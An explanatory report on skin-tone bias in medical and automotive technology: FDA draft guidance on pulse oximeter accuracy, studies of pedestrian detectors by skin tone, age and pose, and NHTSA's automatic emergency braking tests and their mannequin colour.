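A manufacturer whose oximeter passes could print a prominent statement on the package that the device performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones. For prescription devices, the draft recommends that manufacturers publish the average error for each Monk group and across the range of ITA values. A hospital could use these figures to choose between two passing devices with skin tone gaps of 0.2 and 0.9 points.

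All medical oximeters, including those that pass, would carry warnings that skin pigmentation can affect readings, especially at very low oxygen levels. The FDA also plans to publish a list of devices that qualify for the skin tone statement.

The list would be useful because manufacturers already advertise how their oximeters perform on dark skin but have no common test for it. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an Arms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". If that figure pools all skin tones, it could hide a gap between them. For example, with a quarter of volunteers in the darkest group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an oximeter could read 2.1 points too high on average for that group and still have an Arms of 1.6%.

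Medtronic says it designed its newly cleared Nell-EQ technology to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Undark (2025) reports that the company also cites an independent study in which its Nellcor N-595 did better on dark skin than Masimo's Radical 7. Masimo says its own technology is accurate on all skin tones. Publishing each device's errors by group would let buyers check such claims against one another.

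### Oximeters outside the new test

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers also test oximeters it has already cleared, using either a laboratory study or data from ordinary medical care. If a device passes and only its label changes, the FDA intends to review the results within 30 days. The FDA said in an announcement that some current devices may meet the new criteria without major changes to their hardware or software.

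The draft sets no deadline for these tests, and failing to submit results would not by itself take a device off the market. Hospitals can keep using the oximeters they own. The new label gives manufacturers a reason to test good devices, but those that suspect a large gap in accuracy between skin tones have a reason to avoid testing.

The draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation. The FDA does not review these before sale, because their makers do not offer them for diagnosing or treating disease. Many of the oximeters sold in shops and online are of this kind. The FDA did not clear a medical fingertip oximeter for sale without a prescription until February 2024, when it cleared the Masimo MightySat Medical, according to Undark.

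A person with pneumonia may use a wellness oximeter just as they would a medical one, and its optics make it no less likely to read too high. The draft recommends that medical devices state their purpose clearly on the package, but this helps only buyers who know to look for it. As a partial exception, the FDA may consider how a wellness oximeter affects medical software that uses its readings, such as a program that warns of sleep apnoea.

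Under the draft, manufacturers could also submit less evidence on young children. They could test a children's sensor on adults with varied skin tones and add a set of blood samples from children to check that it fits and works. They would need to consider assessing the children's skin tone only if pigmentation at the sensor site is likely to vary more than it did in the adults. Premature babies could therefore remain poorly studied.

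### Costs and unintended effects

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by oximeter researchers Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie, Elizabeth Igaga and colleagues. They call the draft a great step forward but warn that, without refinement, it may have several unintended negative consequences.

The proposed test would cost more to run because it needs 15 times as many volunteers and blood samples as the 2013 minimum. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. A small company might raise its prices, abandon a new design, or avoid review by selling the device as a wellness product, which would leave buyers with less protection than they have now.

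Recruitment may also slow testing. A laboratory needs at least 38 people in the darkest Monk group who are healthy, can tolerate low oxygen and agree to have a tube in an artery. The draft narrows the choice further by excluding people with uneven skin tone on the forehead or at the sensor site. Manufacturers could reduce both problems by sharing a study and testing several oximeters on the same volunteers, as Leeb and colleagues did.

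A smaller study would be cheaper but less able to detect a gap. With only two dark-skinned volunteers, one person's unusual fingers could hide a real bias or make an unbiased oximeter look biased. The FDA chose 150 participants so that a sufficiently accurate device would have at least an 80% chance of meeting each criterion. It allows manufacturers to adjust the study's size as results come in, which could save money if a device's errors are very consistent.

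The test's other weakness is that its volunteers are all healthy, which recruiting more of them would not fix. The FDA's advisers said in 2022 that poor circulation explains part of the difference between patients. For oximeters labelled for use with a weak pulse, the draft suggests testing with an electronic device that imitates a very faint signal. But it also cites the international oximeter standard's warning that such devices are unsuitable for judging the accuracy of oxygen readings. An oximeter could therefore pass every recommended test without being tried on a dark-skinned patient with poor circulation.

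The draft is not legally binding, which limits what it can achieve. Kadija Ferryman, who studies ethics and health technology at Johns Hopkins, told MedTech Dive that "this is guidance, not requirements". Manufacturers may propose another method if it satisfies the law. The FDA can still question a weak application, so manufacturers have more reason to follow its advice than an ordinary suggestion. But the clearance summaries give little sign that they felt bound by the 2013 minimum, which was much easier to meet.

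### Still a draft in late 2026

The FDA asked for comments by 10 March 2025, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The guidance then appeared to lose priority. It is on neither of the two priority lists in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA medical device centre's plan for the year from October 2025. It is on a third list, of documents "under construction", with the new title *Pulse Oximeters – Assessing Clinical and Scientific Evidence*. The new title may reflect a rewrite, but it doesn't show whether the limits would change.

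The FDA's website still marked the guidance as a draft in April 2026. On 1 October 2026, the agency published its priorities for the following year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that they include finalising the oximeter guidance, but on a second-tier list of guidance that the FDA will publish if resources permit. The agency has not abandoned the proposal, but may not finish it by the end of September 2027. Until it does, the 2013 guidance remains its current advice.

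### The international standard and the UK review

The FDA takes its laboratory procedure from ISO 80601-2-61, the international oximeter standard. The 2017 edition, which the draft cites, allows an Arms of up to 4% and sets no limit on the gap between skin tones. In the ten-person example above, an oximeter could read 8.3 points too high for the two dark-skinned volunteers and still meet that limit. Tightening the international standard would affect manufacturers that never apply to the FDA.

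The UK government commissioned an independent review of equity in medical devices, led by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool. Her panel concluded in March 2024 that oximeters can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. It recommended that regulators ask for enough clinical data to show that new devices work on darker skin. It also wanted researchers and manufacturers to develop oximeters without skin tone bias.

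For devices already in use, the panel advised patients at home to watch for changes instead of relying on a single reading. The FDA's proposed labels contain similar advice. A constant overestimate does not affect the size of a measured fall, and one that grows as saturation drops makes the fall look only slightly smaller. With the average errors that Bickler and colleagues found in dark-skinned volunteers, a drop in true saturation from 95% to 75% would appear as about 18 points instead of 20. But a patient needs an earlier reading to notice a change, and someone who first uses an oximeter when already ill may not have one.

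The UK government accepted the review's conclusions. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, began asking manufacturers of new devices to describe how they would address bias. The request covers many more kinds of device than the FDA's draft, but it sets no maximum gap between skin tones for oximeters.

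## Pedestrian detectors tested on street images

Many cars with automatic emergency braking use a pedestrian detector, a trained model that finds people in camera images. Studies in 2019 and 2023 reported that such detectors worked worse on people with dark skin. A later revision of the 2023 study found almost no average difference by skin tone, but the detectors missed children far more often than adults. These studies all tested publicly available models on photographs or simulated streets, so they are only indirect evidence about cars on sale.

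### Boxes, scores and misses

A detector takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out regions that might contain an object and then classify each one. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both steps at once, which is faster but usually less accurate. Either kind may draw several overlapping boxes around the same pedestrian, so the software usually keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest.

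Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with ones that people drew by hand. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same width but stops at the knees, so it is only 70 pixels tall. The overlap is 2,800 ÷ 4,000, or 0.70. Most studies count a pedestrian as found if the overlap is at least 0.5. Under a stricter limit of 0.75, this box would count as a miss, even though it is on the right person.

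The detection threshold has an even larger effect. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. A small version of YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of them when every box counted, however low its score. It missed 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8% because it gave most pedestrians high scores. A car maker can't simply choose the lowest threshold, because that would cause more false alarms.

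The gap between two groups also depends on the threshold. A larger version of YOLOv12 missed pedestrians standing with their legs together more often than those with their legs apart. The difference in miss rate was 4.6 percentage points when every box counted and 15.7 points at a threshold of 0.75. A skin tone gap measured at one threshold could likewise be larger or smaller in a car that uses a different one.

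### The first skin tone test, in 2019

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern were the first to measure a skin tone gap in pedestrian detectors. They used BDD100K, a large collection of images taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The images already had a box around each pedestrian but no record of skin tone.

The researchers first tried to label everyone, but many pedestrians were so small that a labeller often gave the same picture different labels at different times. They therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes contained at least 10,000 pixels. Three paid online workers looked at each cropped picture and chose between Fitzpatrick types 1–3, types 4–6, "cannot tell" and "not a person". If at least two agreed on a skin tone, that became the label. This gave 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people in the training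 images. The researchers labelled the test images themselves, which gave 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people.

The workers judged skin colour from photographs taken in whatever light the street had. There were only two broad groups, so many of their errors would have been on people near the middle of the scale.

Wilson and colleagues scored each detector by average precision. As the confidence threshold falls, a detector finds more people but gives more false alarms. Average precision sums up this trade-off in a single score out of 100. The table shows the scores with the strict overlap limit (0.75) and the loose one (0.5). COCO is a collection of everyday photographs that developers often use for training.

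| Test | Strict: light skin | Strict: dark skin | Loose: light skin | Loose: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on COCO, average | 67.1 | 55.9 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| The same, without partly hidden people | 74.6 | 62.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| One model trained on BDD100K | 59.8 | 53.5 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| The same, by day | 63.9 | 58.4 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| The same, at night | 41.7 | 53.2 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
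| The same, with triple weight on dark skin | 63.4 | 58.3 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

With the strict limit, the average gap was about 11 points, and all eight models did better on light skin. With the loose limit, the gap was under one point, and two of the eight did better on dark skin. The models therefore found people in both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around those with dark skin. An inaccurate box could still matter in a car that estimates distance from the box's height, but it is much less dangerous than missing the person.

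Some of the gap under the strict measure may come from how people drew the correct boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that a "person" box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while COCO treats these as separate objects. A model trained on COCO would therefore draw too small a box around someone with luggage. If the 100 dark-skinned people carried more bags, models would score lower on them for a reason unrelated to skin. The gap for one type of model shrank from 9.5 to 6.3 points when they trained it on BDD100K instead.

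They also tested whether crowding or darkness explained the gap, and neither did. A group that appears more often in crowds would get lower scores because its members are more often partly hidden, but removing everyone who was partly hidden left the strict gap slightly wider. The gap also remained in daylight. It reversed at night, but that is very weak evidence because only 15 of the people in the night images had dark skin.

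They tried to narrow the gap by giving dark-skinned people more weight in training, because BDD100K has about 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned ones. Tripling that weight raised the strict score for dark-skinned people from 53.5 to 58.3, close to what light-skinned people had scored before. But the light-skinned score rose too, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change well within the variation between training runs. Both groups may have benefited because the extra weight also made people as a whole count more against the background.

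The main weakness was that the study included only 100 dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on so few people is accurate only to within about 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were tested on the same 100 people. The study gave good reason to look further, but its models are now old and it did not establish that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often.

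### A 7.5-point gap that disappeared

In August 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues released a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They reported that eight detectors were on average 7.52 percentage points less accurate on dark-skinned pedestrians than on light-skinned ones, and the press covered the result widely. They later revised the study and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and a software engineering journal published it in 2025. In the revised results, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of dark-skinned ones. The 0.44-point difference slightly favours dark-skinned pedestrians and is not statistically significant.

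Li and colleagues used the 3,513 skin tone labels that Wilson and colleagues collected for the training images. They also used three sets of street images from Europe, but these contained too few dark-skinned people to be worth labelling by skin tone. The skin tone results therefore come only from US streets, while the age and gender results cover all four sets.

Comparing the two versions detector by detector shows where the gap went. The table gives miss rates in dry weather, which both versions report.

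| Detector | Earlier: light skin | Earlier: dark skin | Revised: light skin | Revised: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
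| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the earlier gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each appeared to miss a third of dark-skinned pedestrians in the earlier version, but fewer than 4% in the revision. Without those two, the earlier gap would have averaged about 1.2 points.

Something probably went wrong when Li and colleagues first ran YOLOX and RetinaNet or processed their output. The skin tone labels are unlikely to be the cause, because the other six detectors' results on the same people hardly changed. YOLOX and RetinaNet's miss rates for men and women also fell sharply between versions, for example from 27.5% to 9.6% for men with YOLOX in dry weather. Losing the detections from some images could produce this pattern, but the published figures can't show exactly what happened.

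The revised average still hides differences between detectors. YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are general detectors, which can also find cars, traffic lights and other objects. Three of them missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people. The gap was 3.90 points for RetinaNet, 2.62 for Faster R-CNN and 2.17 for Cascade R-CNN.

The other four detectors were designed specifically to find pedestrians, and none had a significant gap. Three of them missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Their training would suggest a gap in this direction, because developers usually train ALFNet, CSP and MGAN on CityPersons, a set of German street images with very few dark-skinned people. But those detectors missed about half of all people on US streets, so the change of setting had a much larger effect than skin tone.

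At night, the average gap grew from 0.15 to 3.16 points, again with light-skinned people missed more often, but this increase wasn't significant either. The percentages imply that only 119 of the dark-skinned people appeared in night images, so the test could have missed a moderate gap in either direction. About 15% of each group appeared at night, so darkness can't explain why the general detectors did worse on light-skinned people, though differences in distance, crowding or clothing might.

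The revised study and the 2019 one agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Li and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found at an overlap of 0.5, and at that threshold Wilson and colleagues had also found a gap of less than one point. The newer result is more reliable because it covers almost eight times as many dark-skinned people. But both studies use a rough, two-way skin tone label, which could hide a higher miss rate among people with very dark skin.

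### The larger gap for children

Li and colleagues compared eight detectors on four sets of images. The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Unlike the skin tone gap, this gap appeared consistently, with a significantly higher miss rate for children in 30 of the 32 comparisons. YOLOX, one of the better detectors overall, missed 42.5% of children and 12.6% of adults.

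Detectors probably miss children more often than adults mainly because children appear smaller. Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes in the images, as did children. A 1.1-metre child occupies about 40% as many pixels as a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance, because the child is both shorter and narrower. More pictures of children in the training data might help, but a higher-resolution camera would address the cause more directly.

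Women also had a higher miss rate than men at night, by a significant 3.37 points, though there was almost no difference by day.

Researchers continued to cite the old skin tone results after Li and colleagues corrected them. A 2024 study of detectors in bad weather still cited the 2023 version for the finding that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues credit Wilson and colleagues' 2019 study with finding that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. That figure matches the study's gap for all hours combined, and its night scores were higher for dark skin.

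### Conflicting results from photographs and a simulator

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested DETR, a newer type of detector. It uses a transformer, a model design that can relate every part of an image to every other part. They tested it on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs in which trained reviewers had rated people's skin tone on the Monk scale, and then in a driving simulator.

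In the photographs, DETR found the lightest-skinned people most often and the darkest-skinned least often. This remained true when Pathiraja and colleagues darkened the images by computer, but that method imitates night poorly because it dims every pixel equally and doesn't add the noise a camera produces in low light. When they instead sorted the photographs by the light in the original scene, the gap was clearest in well-lit pictures and nearly absent in dim ones. If weak reflected light were the main cause, the gap should have been larger in the dim pictures.

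Pathiraja and colleagues then kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone label, so that they could count false alarms by group. A false alarm is a box with nobody in it, so it can be assigned to a group only if everyone in the picture belongs to that group. With this filter the result reversed, and DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its average confidence in correct detections.

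The filter may also have changed how many people appeared in each picture. Light-skinned people are much more common in FACET, so a crowd is more likely to be entirely light-skinned than entirely dark-skinned. The remaining pictures of dark-skinned people may therefore have had fewer people in them, and people standing alone are easier to detect. Pathiraja and colleagues instead suggest that DETR distributes its boxes and scores unevenly among people in the same picture. Under either explanation, the other people in a picture can affect the result as much as a person's skin tone.

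A simulator can remove this problem by showing the same street with a different pedestrian. Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and filled a town with copies of one pedestrian at a time. They collected about 1,000 images for each combination of pedestrian and fog level. Skin tone and gender made little difference, but DETR was consistently worse at finding children. In clear air, the largest difference in detection between body sizes was 9.5 points. It fell to 5.0 in the thickest fog, partly because fog made everyone harder to find. The difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car.

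The skin tone result from the simulator is weak evidence of equal performance. CARLA offered only about 50 ready-made pedestrians, so the test used only one figure for each skin tone, and differences in clothes or build could have hidden a small effect of skin tone. Only the figures' faces and hands were bare. Simulated skin also reflects light as the programmers chose, which may not match how real skin reflects headlights.

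Pathiraja and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image DETR used. For two people in the same clothes but with different skin tones, DETR used the whole body rather than patches of bare skin. They suggest this may explain the small effect of skin tone, but their evidence is a visual inspection of a few images.

### Hidden legs and side views

Larger tests of pose support the idea that detectors depend mostly on the outline of the body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* used images labeled with 17 points on each body, such as the knees and eyes, and whether each was visible. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden. The increase was 12.2 percentage points for joints in the upper body and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

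The detectors' miss rate was also 3.3 points lower for people seen from behind than for people facing the camera. If the detectors relied heavily on facial skin, they should have missed people seen from behind more often. This evidence is indirect because Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't record skin tone, and a visible face could still help the detectors find a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car.

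Bare legs are a more likely source of a skin tone gap. They can make up a large part of the visible body in summer, and detectors rely on legs more than any other part. Dark legs might be harder to detect than pale legs against dark tarmac, and easier against bright pavement. Testing detectors on people in shorts, with measured skin tone and different backgrounds, would be much more informative than averaging results again over people in coats.

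In the revised results by Li and colleagues, the average gaps between poses were larger than the overall average skin tone gap of 0.44 points, and some occur in dangerous situations. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind. Pedestrians standing with their legs together, as people do at a kerb, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than those whose legs were apart or bent.

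Extra training reduced some of these gaps. Hiding the left ankle raised the small YOLOv12's miss rate by 32.7 points before the researchers trained it further on pedestrians from CityPersons, and by 20.9 points afterward. Cascade R-CNN, which had the lowest miss rate overall, also had the smallest gaps. Detection can therefore be both better and more equal, but further training on images of German streets would do little to correct a shortage of dark-skinned examples.

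### From a street image to a car that brakes

A miss in one of these tests means that the detector failed to find a person in a single image. Whether that would lead to a collision depends on how far away the person is, what the car does with later images and which other sensors it has.

Distance limits how much skin a camera can record. Take a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree view. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall then appears about

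height in pixels = 1,885 ÷ distance in metres

At 40 metres, the person is 47 pixels tall and the face covers only about 20 to 25 pixels. Clothing makes up most of the rest, and its colour varies far more than skin does. A dark coat on an unlit road is therefore likely to affect detection at this distance much more than dark skin on the face.

By the same arithmetic, a standing adult whose box contains 10,000 pixels is about 158 pixels tall and roughly 12 metres from this camera. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes at full force with no delay. The skin tone labels from BDD100K therefore mostly describe people so close that a car at that speed should already be braking. This limits the skin tone studies, because detection at 20 to 50 metres matters more for preventing a collision. Nobody can reliably judge skin tone from the small pictures of people at those distances,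 but researchers could solve this by photographing volunteers of known skin tone at measured distances.

A car's detector also processes many frames of each pedestrian. Suppose it misses one group in 30% of frames and another in 20%, and the car's tracking software registers a pedestrian who is detected in at least five of ten frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the car misses 4.7% of the first group and 0.6% of the second. Tracking makes misses much rarer for both groups, but raises the ratio between their miss rates from 1.5 to more than 7. In practice, frames are far from independent, because a person who is half hidden or badly lit in one is usually still so in the next. If the detector missed the same people in every frame, tracking would leave the miss rates at 30% and 20%.

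A car can detect a person and still respond incorrectly. Pathiraja and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path after each change.

Other sensors could detect pedestrians the camera misses, but how much they reduce the skin tone gap depends on how the car combines them. Radar should not respond to skin tone, and lidar should be affected only slightly. Suppose the camera misses 10% of one group and 5% of another, while the radar independently misses 10% of both. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. If both must detect the pedestrian, which a designer might require to prevent false alarms, the car misses 19% and 14.5%, so 4.5 points of the camera's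 5-point gap remain. Some cars rely on cameras alone, so they have no other sensor to make up for the detector's misses.

Li and colleagues note that Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, uses detectors from the YOLO family, which includes the public model YOLOX. But a company can train the same design on its own images, use a better camera or set a different threshold. Any of these could widen or close a gap, so YOLOX's results in the revised study may not hold for a car that uses a related detector.

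To settle the question for a particular car, its maker would need to report miss rates by measured skin tone, at the distances and thresholds the car uses, with separate results for night and for bare arms and legs. Outsiders can't calculate these rates from public models, but they can test the complete vehicle on a track, where the camera, tracking, radar and brakes all affect whether it stops.

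## Automatic braking tests and the colour of the test mannequin

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which will require new cars to stop for a pedestrian mannequin in track tests by day and in near darkness. The mannequin's skin can be any shade from very dark to very light, but the standard does not appear to require tests at both ends of that range. When the agency tried its pedestrian tests on six cars, lighting made a large difference to the results, but the agency did not report them by skin tone.

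### Pedestrian tests by day and in the dark

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the pedestrian tests. A car drives towards a mannequin at a steady speed, and the driver does not brake. The tester can choose any speed from 10 km/h up to the maximum in the standard's table.

| What the mannequin does | Car's top speed | Daylight test | Dark test |
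|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right | 60 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| Adult crosses from the left at a faster pace | 60 km/h | Yes | No |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | Yes | No |
| Adult stands in the lane | 55 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 65 km/h | Yes | Yes |

Each run begins four seconds before the car would hit the mannequin. At 55 km/h, the car is then 61 metres from an adult mannequin standing in the lane. The car needs about 15 metres to stop at full braking force. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car has to recognise the mannequin from at least about 22 metres away. The people with skin tone labels in the street-image studies were mostly closer than that, so a track test can cover distances that those studies could not.

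The child test leaves much less time. The parked cars can hide the child until about 1.6 seconds before the child reaches the middle of the car's path. At 50 km/h, the car covers 22 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves roughly 0.7 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes. This test takes place only in daylight, although image-based detectors miss children far more often than adults.

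The daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux of light on the track. In the dark tests, the car's headlamps light the track, and other light must not exceed 0.2 lux, about as much as a full moon gives. Testers run the dark tests with the lower beams, which drivers use in traffic, and again with the upper beams.

The dark tests matter because so many pedestrians die at night. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA counted 4,069 pedestrians killed in 2019 by the front of a car or light truck, about 77% of them in the dark. About 36% of the deaths happened on unlit roads and 40% on roads with street lighting. The standard has no test between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes most lit streets. A car that passes in near darkness should usually brake for a pedestrian on a lit street too, but street lamps, unlike headlamps,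 can light a person from behind or from one side.

### No contact and no second try

To pass, the car must not touch the mannequin. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to allow several attempts at each test, with a pass mark such as five successful runs in seven. NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests.

Refusing to allow repeated attempts could help people whom a car detects less reliably. Suppose a car hits a pale mannequin in 2% of runs and a dark one in 10%. If it had to avoid contact in at least five of seven runs, the car would pass about 97% of the time with the dark mannequin and almost always with the pale one. If it had to avoid contact in all seven, it would pass 87% of the time with the pale mannequin and only 48% with the dark one.

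The no-contact rule also penalises late detection. If a car would otherwise have stopped just short of someone standing in its lane, a delay in braking causes a collision at

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)

Suppose a car travelling at 55 km/h (15.3 metres per second) brakes at 8 metres per second squared and normally stops just before the mannequin. If it brakes 0.2 seconds late, it hits the mannequin at about 25 km/h. A detector could cause such a delay if its confidence score for a dark-skinned person took a few more camera frames to pass the threshold. But a car that normally stops 5 metres short would still stop almost 2 metres short after the same delay, and it would pass. The test result would not show the difference in detection, but a tester could see it by recording when the car began to brake.

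The standard also limits false alarms, with two tests at 80 km/h. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other. Automatic braking must not slow the car much more than the driver's own braking would. Neither test includes an object that looks like a person, so a car could pass both and still brake for a picture of a pedestrian on a roadside poster.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) calls the no-contact rule "practically impossible with available technology". The Alliance, which represents most carmakers in the US market, prefers the European approach, in which a car may either avoid a collision or reduce its severity. A car that slows from 55 to 15 km/h before hitting someone has probably saved a life, yet it fails the US test. To find a skin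 tone gap, it would be best to record the impact speed as well as the pass or fail. If a car hit a dark mannequin at 30 km/h and a pale one at 10 km/h, both runs would be failures, but the difference would matter greatly to a real pedestrian.

### A skin colour borrowed from the bicyclist standard

The mannequin has to resemble a person to both cameras and radar, so its specifications cover its shape, colours, radar reflection and moving legs. The agency based the mannequin on an international standard for pedestrian targets. That standard specified no skin colour, so the agency used the range from the matching standard for bicyclist targets, from very dark to very light. The mannequin wears a black shirt and blue trousers.

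The range of permitted skin shades seems to give the tester more choice rather than widen the test. Standard 127 lists the direction, speed, position and lighting for every pedestrian test, but it does not list skin colour as something to vary. It defines the mannequin only as a device that meets the specifications, and a mannequin of any shade in the range does. The agency could apparently test a car with a single mannequin, whether dark or pale.

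The range of colours still puts some pressure on carmakers. In the US, they certify their own cars and, unlike makers of medical oximeters, need no government approval before sale, but the agency can later buy a car and test it. A carmaker that had tried only pale mannequins would risk failing if the agency chose a dark one. Carmakers must likewise be ready for every speed in the permitted range, because the Code of Federal Regulations lets the tester select any of them. But if every test laboratory buys the same pale mannequin, carmakers don't face the risk of a dark one in practice.

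Even testing with mannequins at both ends of the colour range would show little about how well a detector handles bare skin, because the shirt and trousers cover most of the body and the mannequin never faces the car. Its back is to the car when it stands in the lane or walks along it, and the camera sees its face only in the crossing tests, from the side. A detector could therefore pass with a dark and a pale mannequin and still have trouble with a dark-skinned person in shorts and a T-shirt.

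The fixed clothes also help isolate the effect of skin colour. If a car brakes later for a dark mannequin than for a pale one in identical clothes, on the same track and in the same light, skin colour is a likely cause. Studies of street photographs cannot match people so closely.

### The request for tests across skin tones

NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on its proposal, about 970 of them from individuals. According to the agency, many individuals who supported the rule described children, wheelchair users and people with dark skin as particularly vulnerable. Some commenters asked the agency to make sure cars detect people of every skin colour. Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, objected to mannequins with white faces.

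Luminar had a commercial interest in a harder test, which could increase demand for lidar because lidar is less affected by skin colour than cameras are. Its objection could still be valid, because a white mannequin face may be brighter than any real one, which could make it easier to detect than a person of any skin tone.

The agency agreed that automatic braking should work for everyone, but said nobody had shown current systems fail on people with dark skin. That was a fair description of the evidence. The published studies had tested publicly available detectors on photographs, and even there the gap was uncertain. No commenter had produced track test results from cars on sale.

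The reply is weaker as a reason not to require the test. To produce such results, a commenter would need several new cars, a closed track, a robot platform to move the mannequin and at least two mannequins that differ only in skin colour. Few members of the public have these, while the agency was already testing cars on a track and could have repeated some runs with a second mannequin at modest cost. The reply also presents the lack of evidence as reassuring, although hardly anyone had looked for any.

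A better argument for the agency's position is that each added test condition multiplies the number of runs. Commenters also wanted tests with bicyclists, wheelchairs and higher speeds. If the agency could add only one condition, the evidence for a skin tone gap in cars would not clearly justify choosing skin tone over the others.

### Six cars and two headlamp settings

In 2023 NHTSA tested six vehicles, ranging from a Toyota Corolla to an electric Ford pickup. Five were 2023 models and one was a 2024 model. For each test, NHTSA published the highest speed at which each vehicle avoided the mannequin. The table shows how many of the six avoided it at the test's top speed.

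| Test | Daylight | Dark, upper beams | Dark, lower beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, 60 km/h | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Adult stands in the lane, 55 km/h | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Adult walks along the lane, 65 km/h | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 18 | 16 | 15 | 8 |

The cars did almost as well with high beams as in daylight, but with low beams they avoided the mannequin in only 8 of the 18 combinations of car and test. No car did better with low beams than with high beams. One car avoided the standing mannequin at 55 km/h in daylight and with high beams, but only up to 20 km/h with low beams. The same car avoided the walking mannequin at up to 50 km/h in daylight but hit it at every speed tested in the dark, with either setting.

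To pass, a car has to avoid the mannequin at every speed in the range, so these counts are not full passes. Some cars hit it at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. One car avoided it at every speed tested, in all the pedestrian tests. In its reply to the petitions, NHTSA said that the car that met the requirements cost less than the average new car, which suggests that good performance in the dark does not need expensive equipment.

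Comparing the columns isolates the effect of lighting fairly well, because the cars and tasks stayed the same. Low beams point down and to the side to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light a person's legs before the upper body and don't reach as far ahead. Six cars are too few to represent the market, but a November 2026 NHTSA press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports a similar problem in newer cars. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

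Lighting probably matters more than skin tone for detecting a clothed adult at 20 or 30 metres, because headlamp settings change how much light reaches the whole body, while skin tone affects only the few uncovered parts. The six-car tests can't establish this, however, because the agency did not report results for different skin colours.

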